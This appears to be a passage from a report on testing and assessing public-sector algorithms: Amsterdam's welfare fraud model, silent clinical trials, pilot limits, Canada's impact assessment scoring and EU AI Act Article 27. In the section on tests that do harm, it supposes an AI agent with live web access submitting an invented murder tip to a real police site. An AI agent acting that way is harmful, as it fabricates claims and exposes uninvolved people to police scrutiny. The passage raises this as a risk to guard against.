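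However, the Participation Council had recommended the same outcome 20 months earlier, at much lower cost. Its argument about proportionality did not depend on how well the model worked, so no pilot could have settled it. The argument has a weak point, because the model was designed to detect errors of every kind, including honest mistakes that would later put someone in debt, and honest mistakes are more common than fraud. But the city should have made that point to the council in 2022, and someone with authority should have decided then whether even an accurate and unbiased model would justify scoring every applicant.

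Others think the project ended too soon. Its manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that the city's figures showed bias in their work. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias and has postponed it several times.

The alderman required certainty that the model did not discriminate. No pilot of this size could provide that, and the caseworkers would not meet the standard either. Before the pilot, the city could have decided which groups to compare, how large a gap between them it would accept relative to the gap in its caseworkers' decisions, and how many applications it needed to measure that gap. Stopping was still reasonable on the evidence available, because the pilot had shown no clear benefit that could justify the risk.

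### Running a system in silence

The city could have learned some of this from a *silent trial*, without exposing any applicant to the model. In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases in the place where it would be used, but decision-makers do not see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in medicine across 16 countries.

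*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of an AI model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some infants have swollen kidneys because urine does not drain properly. Many recover on their own, but a few have an obstruction that needs surgery, and the tests to identify them can involve catheters, needles and radioactive tracers. The team had built the model to predict from an ultrasound image which kidneys would need surgery. From August to December 2020, researchers recorded its predictions for new patients while doctors treated those patients as usual.

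The table shows the results. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original data, set aside for testing | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
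| Same images, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images, also converted to the original file format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that were not obstructed. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance. The team had suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for those differences barely helped.

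Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and tested it silently again on a new group of patients. Amsterdam's data scientists had no equivalent step, as far as Lighthouse Reports' account shows. The live pilot seems to have been the first time the reweighted model was run on new applications. A few weeks of silent testing would at least have shown how many people the model would flag.

Silent trials often reveal smaller faults of this kind. *DEPLOYR* reports that most of 12 models predicting laboratory results scored several percentage points lower on live data than on old records. One likely reason is that the old records included information that would not yet have reached the system when it had to make a live prediction.

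Silent runs also show how common the problem is among current patients. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 20.3 percent of the chest scans in the test data came from patients who soon got worse, compared with only 10.1 percent in the silent run. A model that caught 80 percent of such patients and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rest would be right in about half of its alarms on the test data, but in fewer than a third during the silent run.

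A silent trial would be harder to run in a welfare office than in a hospital, because the hospital eventually learns which babies needed surgery. If a silent model flags an application that the caseworker approves, nobody learns whether the flag was correct unless someone checks. The office would have to pay staff to re-examine a sample of both flagged and unflagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, much as Amsterdam did with flagged applications before its pilot.

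### What silence leaves out

By the end, the kidney model missed very few obstructions, but it still flagged almost half of the unobstructed kidneys. In the second silent trial, this works out to about 73 correct flags and 293 wrong ones. A doctor who knows that four in five flags are wrong might ignore them all, while a worried parent who sees one might ask for an invasive test. The silent trial could not show which would happen, because nobody treating the children saw the flags.

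A large randomised trial of alerts in hospital records suggests how much the effect of an alert depends on how staff respond. The software looked for diagnoses that were missing from a patient's problem list. In one group it alerted staff, and in the other it only logged the alerts it would have shown. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* reports that staff added the missing diagnosis in 22.1 percent of cases with an alert and in 2.3 percent without one. The alerts clearly worked, but staff did not act on nearly four out of five. Although the silent log recorded almost 300,000 missing entries, it did not show whether alerts would work or how often staff would act on them.

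People can also change what the system does. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while so that they aren't overwhelmed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated the effect of muting on a sepsis warning and found that its AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. This is probably because patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, and muting those also hides the later, correct alarm. In a silent trial, that later alarm would have counted as a success. The simulation used data from one regional health system, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

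These are examples of the ripple effect error, and the remedy is to show the output to some people while still running the system silently for others. Penda, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, did this with a tool that warns clinicians of possible mistakes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), one group of clinicians saw the warnings, while for the other group the software only recorded them. This let Penda compare how the two groups handled the same kinds of mistake. Observers who sat with clinicians also found that the clinics' computers were often too slow to deliver the advice in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed. If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check silent for a random half of the applications, it would have had the missing comparison with caseworkers.

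Once people act on a model's output, it also becomes harder to tell whether the model was right. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had an operation. That works while surgeons can't see the model's output. In live use, a surgeon might operate partly because the model flagged the kidney, and the operation would then count as proof that the flag was correct. This is a good reason to record outcomes the model hasn't influenced before showing anyone its output.

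The medical literature therefore treats a silent trial as one stage among several. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in reproductive health, sets out three stages. The first is a silent phase to check data, timing and the number of alerts. The second is a small live pilot to see whether staff understand the output and why they override it, and the third is a comparative study of what happens to patients. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who worked on the kidney trial, leads an international project on guidance for silent trials and wants hospitals to be required to run one before they adopt an AI tool.

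### When the test does the harm

A silent system that only makes predictions affects nobody outside the test, but an AI agent that can use websites may act on the outside world even when its developer is only trying it out.

Suppose a developer gives an agent live internet access to test how well it handles online forms, and the agent submits an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website. Detectives would lose little time on a tip that looks like spam, but a convincing one may lead them to question someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

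The police and anyone they questioned would be affected people in the sense used here, but they would have had no reason to expect a test and no chance to object. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the agent on imitation websites, as in the simulated customer-service and coding tests described earlier, but those tests miss faults that appear only on real websites.

As a middle course, the developer could let the agent read real websites but block it from submitting forms, sending messages or creating accounts. Someone should also read the logs every day during the test. Outsiders who don't know about the test can't report that it has gone wrong, so the developer has to notice any problems.

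Ordinary pilots impose risks on outsiders as well. Some of Smart Check's applicants presumably faced an investigation they would otherwise have avoided. An office can reduce this harm by keeping the pilot small and quickly compensating people for mistakes, though it will also learn less from a smaller pilot.

### Too small and too short

Smart Check's 1,582 applications were enough to show that the model flagged too many people, but far too few to reveal rare harms. A kind of mistake that never occurred in the pilot could still affect about one applicant in 530, according to the statistical rule used earlier for replayed enquiries. In a city with 4,000 applicants a year, that could be seven or eight people, one of whom might lose a home.

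Small groups raise the same problem, even for common harms. De Zwart's warning about women with a migration background was reasonable, but a pilot of this size might include only a few dozen wrongly flagged women from that group. If the office then looked separately at the mothers among them, or at those in one district, it would be comparing very few people. It could easily miss real bias, and if it made enough comparisons, it could just as easily find apparent bias almost anywhere.

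Other harms take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. A family overpaid in May may not receive a repayment demand until the next year. Applicants may tell their neighbours about the investigations, and some of those neighbours may never apply. Caseworkers who stop screening files will not lose the skill in four months.

Discovering that a system causes harm can take years. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple set of rules to give more than 350,000 students a risk score and decide which of them to check for misuse of their grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the system contributed to indirect discrimination. The auditors who examined it in 2023 relied on figures about students' origins from the national statistics office. Without those figures, the agency could have run a pilot for years and not seen the discrimination.

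Using a system in many branches can cause harms that using it in one cannot. If one branch of the welfare office sends an extra 20 appeals a month to a tribunal, the tribunal can probably cope. If 50 branches do, the tribunal gets an extra 1,000 a month, and everyone waits longer, including people whose cases don't involve the program. Applicants who would not bother to study a tool used in one district may share advice about one used across the country. And if every city buys the same model, a person it wrongly flags in one city can expect to be wrongly flagged in the others.

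Pilots also tend to get more care than usual. Amsterdam trained its staff to use the output and supported them as they used it. An office that expands a successful pilot should expect each case to get less attention, so it might run one branch with only the training and staff it could provide at every branch.

### What older systems could have told an assessor

Systems that have run for years provide some of the evidence that pilots lack. In hindsight, though, an assessor can easily believe that the harm was obvious all along. To help guard against this, the assessor should ask whether someone could have answered the decisive question with the information available at the time, and whether the same question would also have raised concerns about harmless systems.

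*Rotterdam's welfare model.* The website *rotterdam risk score* explains that Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. According to Global Voices' *Undertones*, the inputs included age, sex, language skills, the length of the recipient's last relationship, and a caseworker's opinion of the recipient's ability to influence others. Being female, young, a parent or multilingual raised a person's score. Experts judged the model only slightly better than choosing people at random.

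Before release, the city should have asked how often the model would flag women, parents and people with limited Dutch, and how many more errors it would find than a random draw. This criticism relies little on hindsight, because the city already held data on these characteristics, which the model used as inputs, and could have run the comparison on past cases. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

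The first half of the question would not have been enough alone, because it would also have raised concerns about Amsterdam's caseworkers and probably about most ways of choosing whom to investigate. The two halves together would have been hard to ignore, because a city can hardly defend a disparity that comes with almost no improvement over chance.

Over six years, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

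The authorities had used a self-learning model that could select people by characteristics such as nationality. High-scoring applications went to staff who knew that the score was high but could not see why. Some later told investigators they might have searched the documents extra carefully to confirm the high score. Parents had to produce annual statements, timesheets and proof of payment, sometimes for several years. Officials could also class a parent as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred that parent from repaying the money in instalments.

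An assessor could have applied the rules on evidence and repayment to a hypothetical family that the model flagged by mistake. This would have shown how a missing timesheet could turn into a debt the family could not pay, even if the assessor didn't know how accurate the model was. The assessor could also have asked whether the model used nationality, which would have been even quicker.

It is less certain that the answers would have changed anything. Parliament was pressing for a tougher approach to fraud, so officials might have understood the danger and accepted it. The model was also only one cause. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm as playing a leading role, while Amnesty International (2023) says more cautiously that one contributed to the scandal. The records were too poor for later investigators to reconstruct which decisions had depended on a score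 alone. A harsh repayment system would have hurt wrongly accused families even if caseworkers had picked them by hand, though perhaps fewer or different ones. An assessor who had tested only the model would therefore have missed most of the danger.

In 2011 a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the results using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Over time, the judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed hearings and crime by released defendants also increased.

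A short pilot would have made the tool seem more influential than it was, because it would have ended before the judges went back to their habits. Nobody in 2011 could have known how fast the effect would fade, but it was clear that judges remained free to disagree with the tool, so it was useful to ask who would notice if they stopped following its recommendations, and when. People can disagree with any tool that only gives advice, so this question is a reason to set dates for later checks rather than to reject the tool.

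Those checks should cover how often judges override recommendations and for which defendants. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across regions. These results are compatible because Albright studied judges' first bail decisions, while Stevenson studied who ended up in jail.

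In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from a sentencing tool by giving lenient sentences to young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Counting overrides would have revealed the pattern, but not whether it was a fault, because youth raised a defendant's risk score while many judges evidently also saw it as a reason for leniency.

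## Impact assessments required by governments

Rotterdam never tested its welfare model for bias, though it already held the data to do so. Governments can make organisations check a system before release by requiring an *impact assessment*, a documented review of the system's likely effects. Canadian federal departments have had to do these assessments for several years. The European Union has put a similar requirement into law, but no organisation has to comply until December 2027.

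### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is an online questionnaire that federal departments must complete for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision. An administrative decision is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the duty can apply to any automated decision system, whether or not it uses AI. A federal department that used a rule-based program like Avola would therefore need an assessment.

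The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the assessment is scored. As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
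| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The department calculates its result in three steps.

1. Add the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80 percent of the maximum, subtract 15 percent from the raw score.
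3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 percent is Level I, up to 50 percent is Level II, up to 75 percent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

The level determines which safeguards the department must provide. The table lists some requirements from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

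| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses, and proof that staff completed them |
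| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the data and model for bias before launch, monitor the results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

Suppose the welfare office belonged to a federal department and its screening program had a raw score of 96, or 57 percent. With 61 mitigation points, just under the threshold, the program would be at Level III. With 62 points, its score would fall to 81.6, or 48 percent, which is Level II. The extra point would allow the program to refuse a benefit with no person involved, and nobody senior would have to approve it.

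Any scheme with fixed levels has borderline cases like this. The discount also gives departments a reason to consult people and plan for appeals early. But because the department answers the questions itself, an official who wants to avoid a slow approval has a reason to look for the point needed to qualify for the discount.

### Harm as one part of a sum

Adding the points together can hide a serious harm. A project with the worst possible answers about its decision and its impact, but no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, which is Level II. Such a project is unlikely, because a system that can badly hurt people usually also holds sensitive data or serves vulnerable groups, which adds points. Even so, the questions about data can contribute more to the score than those about impact.

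*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard from human rights work that judges severity by how many people a harm affects, how grave it is, and whether anyone can put it right. The AIA includes questions about how long an impact will last and whether it is reversible, but a low score for data can offset a bad answer. The Treasury Board Secretariat could prevent this by setting a minimum level for any project that scores very highly on impact, much as NIST's index uses the worst of its three scores instead of their average.

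The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If 12 of the screening program's 96 points came from questions that staff couldn't answer, the score would drop to 84 and the program would move from Level III to Level II. An office that has never checked how its program treats people with disabilities could therefore end up with fewer safeguards than one that checked and found a problem.

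The department has to complete the questionnaire again before launch, when it should know more, and someone may ask it for documentary evidence. It would still be safer to score unknown risks at the maximum until the department investigates them.

No level sets a limit on wrongful refusals. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian members of parliament that people looked for a standard they would have to meet, but nobody had developed one (testimony published by openparliament.ca). A department can therefore meet every requirement for its level without deciding which errors it would accept or what baseline it would use.

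### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain *deployers* (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use AI for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or risk and pricing in life and health insurance. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text of the article.

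Whether Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires an assessment depends partly on who uses the system. A welfare office that screens claims would have to do one. A private supermarket that ranks job applicants would not, even though the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. A hospital's sepsis alert might be high-risk under a separate part of the Act that covers regulated products, such as medical devices, and Article 27 does not apply to systems in that part.

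The assessment has six required parts. The right-hand column shows what the welfare office might write.

| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The program flags claims, and caseworkers telephone applicants before refusing |
| For how long and how often | Every new claim for one year |
| Who is likely to be affected in this context | Applicants, especially those who work shifts or speak the office's language poorly; their children and landlords |
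| Specific risks of harm to those people | An eligible applicant misses the call and loses a month's benefit |
| How people will oversee the system | A caseworker can overrule any flag |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Back payment within a week, a complaints line, and a named manager who can suspend the program |

A less careful office could write only "benefit applicants" in the third row and "incorrect decisions" in the fourth. It would need methods such as context specification or STPA to give specific answers. Even a thorough assessment could omit the baseline, because Article 27 does not require comparing the system with current practice or with a policy that needs no AI.

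The Act does not require deployers to consult affected people. A recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, says only that deployers "could" involve those people's representatives. Canada's questionnaire doesn't make consulting clients compulsory either, but it awards points for consultation and asks whether the consultations raised concerns.

After the assessment, the deployer must send the filled-in template to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act, except in some urgent cases. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) criticises the procedure as a self-assessment with few requirements beyond submitting the form. A separate part of the Act requires public authorities to register their use of such systems in an EU database, with a summary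 of the assessment. The public will still see less than in Canada, where departments publish their final results.

Article 27 also allows deployers "in similar cases" to rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. This could save a small office a lot of repeated work. But if two offices count as similar because they bought the same program, the second may make the portability error in its official assessment by copying the first one's conclusions even though its own caseworkers make no telephone calls.

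### The position in December 2026

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force and postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law's official text, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

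The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The European Commission opened it to public comment on 16 November 2026, with a deadline of 15 January 2027, and invited deployers to try it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the template once the Commission has finalised it. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on it. Legal scholars had already suggested what it should contain, including Mantelero (2024) in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

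The Omnibus also changed how the assessment fits with the data protection impact assessment that European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the original wording, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, the new assessment "shall complement" the older one. Deployers may now refer to sections of the older assessment or copy in the relevant parts. Reuse makes sense for a description of the program, which would be the same in both. But a data protection officer may have had no reason to consider a landlord waiting for the rent, so the office should check whose interests a section covers before copying it.

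Many systems will have longer to comply. If a supplier put a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A bank using an old credit-scoring system has no final deadline unless the system's design changes significantly.

The exemption may also cover offices that start using a system after the deadline. Under a recital in the Omnibus, it extends to further copies of a product if the supplier lawfully sold or put into service the first copy before the deadline. Suppose a supplier first sold the screening program in 2026 and a welfare office installed an unchanged copy in 2028. On a plain reading, the office might not have to assess it until 2030. The recital is mostly about suppliers' obligations, so the Commission or a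 court might decide otherwise. If that reading is right, when an office must assess a system depends on whether the design has changed, even though the harm may come from using the same design in a new setting.

An office can assess an AI system's impact before the law requires it to. However, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations developing, selling or using high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. The finding comes from interviews with providers, deployers and experts in several countries, so it doesn't measure how common the difficulty is. A template lists the topics an assessment should cover, but these organisations also need methods for investigating them.

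### Inside a completed assessment

The Government of Canada's public register of completed assessments, on its *Open Government Portal*, includes entries for a veterans' mental health benefit and for the recognition of vaccination certificates in ArriveCAN, an app for travellers. The register grew slowly at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself.

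The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a record for a machine learning system used in employment insurance work. The system has a raw score of 30 and is rated Level I. Its mitigation score of 29 was too low to reduce the raw score. At that level, the department did not have to arrange an expert review or notify clients that it was using the system.

As a safeguard, the department says officers recalculate a client's file if the client asks about it. But clients who don't know about the system have less reason to ask. The safeguard and the lack of a notice requirement may each look reasonable when read separately on the form, but together they leave out people who never suspect a mistake. The department may have told clients voluntarily, and one record isn't enough to establish how common such gaps are.

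Still, a completed assessment gives outsiders something definite to question, as the rights assessment of Avola did by giving no figure for errors.

Researchers could use the Canadian register to find out how specifically assessments usually identify the people affected. Two people could grade each record on this independently.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| General | "Clients" |
| Identifies a group | "Clients with disabilities" |
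| Explains how the harm happens | "Clients who cannot use the telephone may miss the request for documents and lose their benefit" |
| Includes people who never use the system | "Their landlords may receive the rent late" |

The researchers would also need to check the grades against complaints or appeals, because a department might describe the wrong harm in great detail. They should compare scores only within the same version of the questionnaire. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government has changed both the questions and the scoring method.

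### Easy to complete, or effective

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), Glen Berman, Nitesh Goyal and Michael Madaio analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of tools for responsible AI, including documentation methods and software. Most of the evaluations examined usability, such as whether developers found the tool clear, and few examined whether it changed how people built AI.

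Officials will rush through a form they can't understand, but a form that is easy to use can also make it easier to give empty answers. If deployers in the Commission's trial of its template only fill in the draft and comment on it, the Commission will learn which questions are confusing, but not whether the answers identify the people who later suffer harm.

A harder test of the template would follow the design suggested earlier for forecasts of harm. Teams would assess past systems, such as Rotterdam's welfare model, using only information from before release. Some would use the template and others would start from a blank page. The template would be worth the effort if the teams using it identified more of the harms that later occurred without raising more false alarms.

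### Measured impacts and real harms

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt even a well-completed form. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and concluded that an "impact" is something institutions construct to evaluate a project. For example, people who live beside a new road lose sleep, but a planning authority may record the impact as an average noise level. The number is useful because the authority can set a limit and hold the builder to it. But a few very loud lorries can wake people every night without pushing the average over the limit.

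Metcalf and colleagues warn that organisations may define algorithmic impacts in ways that are easy to manage but far from what people experience. They recommend defining impacts as close to the actual harms as possible, with help from affected communities, and making sure someone has the authority to demand changes. De Miguel Velazquez draws on this argument to explain why an assessment should not be judged on usability alone.

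Canada's scheme partly bears out the warning. A lost benefit adds a few points to a total that also includes the security classification of the data, and a low total can remove the duty to notify people, as in the employment insurance record. However, the questionnaire also covers health, dignity, economic interests and the effects on people with several overlapping identities, so its designers did not count only what was convenient. The scheme's larger weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to compare the score with what later happens to the people affected.

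### Compliance and learning

Andrew Selbst, who led the paper on the five errors of abstraction, examines firms' incentives in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Regulators depend on firms for information about their systems, so firms will have considerable freedom in how they carry out an assessment. Selbst expects them to use that freedom to protect profits and avoid legal liability. A firm's lawyers may prefer a vague sentence about "possible errors" to a precise one that a claimant could quote in court. He therefore doubts that requiring assessments will do much in the short term to make firms reduce harm early.

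He still supports it, because regulators can learn from even incomplete documents how firms build systems and what problems they run into. Over time, regular assessment might also change what engineers consider normal.

Selbst wrote mainly about private firms, whereas the Canadian duty applies to government departments and Article 27 largely to public services. Public bodies have less reason to protect profits, but they have other reasons to prefer a low score. In Canada, a score above 50 percent means more reviews and requires the department head's approval. The register's slow start fits his prediction about compliance, although departments may also have had few new systems to assess.

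There is better evidence that regulators learn. The first review of the Canadian directive clarified its requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality, and the second led to guidance on interpreting it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. In November 2024, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that each assessment should have to be approved, as well as completed and published.

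These changes show that the government has kept working on the form, but not that the form has protected anyone. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* attributes the June 2025 amendments to feedback from experts inside and outside government. Experts can point out a missing question, but the government would have to track the systems after release to learn which answers predict harm.

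### Whether an assessment can stop a system

No assessment result forbids a system under either scheme. In Canada, a higher score requires more safeguards, and at Levels III and IV the head of the department or the Treasury Board could refuse approval. Under Article 27, the deployer informs the authority and may go ahead, even if the assessment describes serious harm. The authority can still act if the system breaks other rules in the AI Act.

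Two voluntary guides cover the decision to proceed or the assessment method more fully than the compulsory forms do. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has a "Map" function, in which an organisation describes the context, the people affected and the likely impacts. NIST intends this to support an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) offers guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment. An office could use either to prepare its answers to a compulsory form.

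None of the assessments described here stopped a system; Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check because of a pilot. But the Canadian register may leave out any projects that an assessment stopped. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and it publishes the second version as the final result. If the first version persuades officials to drop a project, there may be no second version to publish.

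The government could correct this by publishing the first version too, even for projects that never launch. Readers could then see whether a department had later removed a variable, added an appeal route or abandoned the project. Some officials might write less frankly if they knew the first version would become public, so the government could delay publishing it until the department had made its decision.
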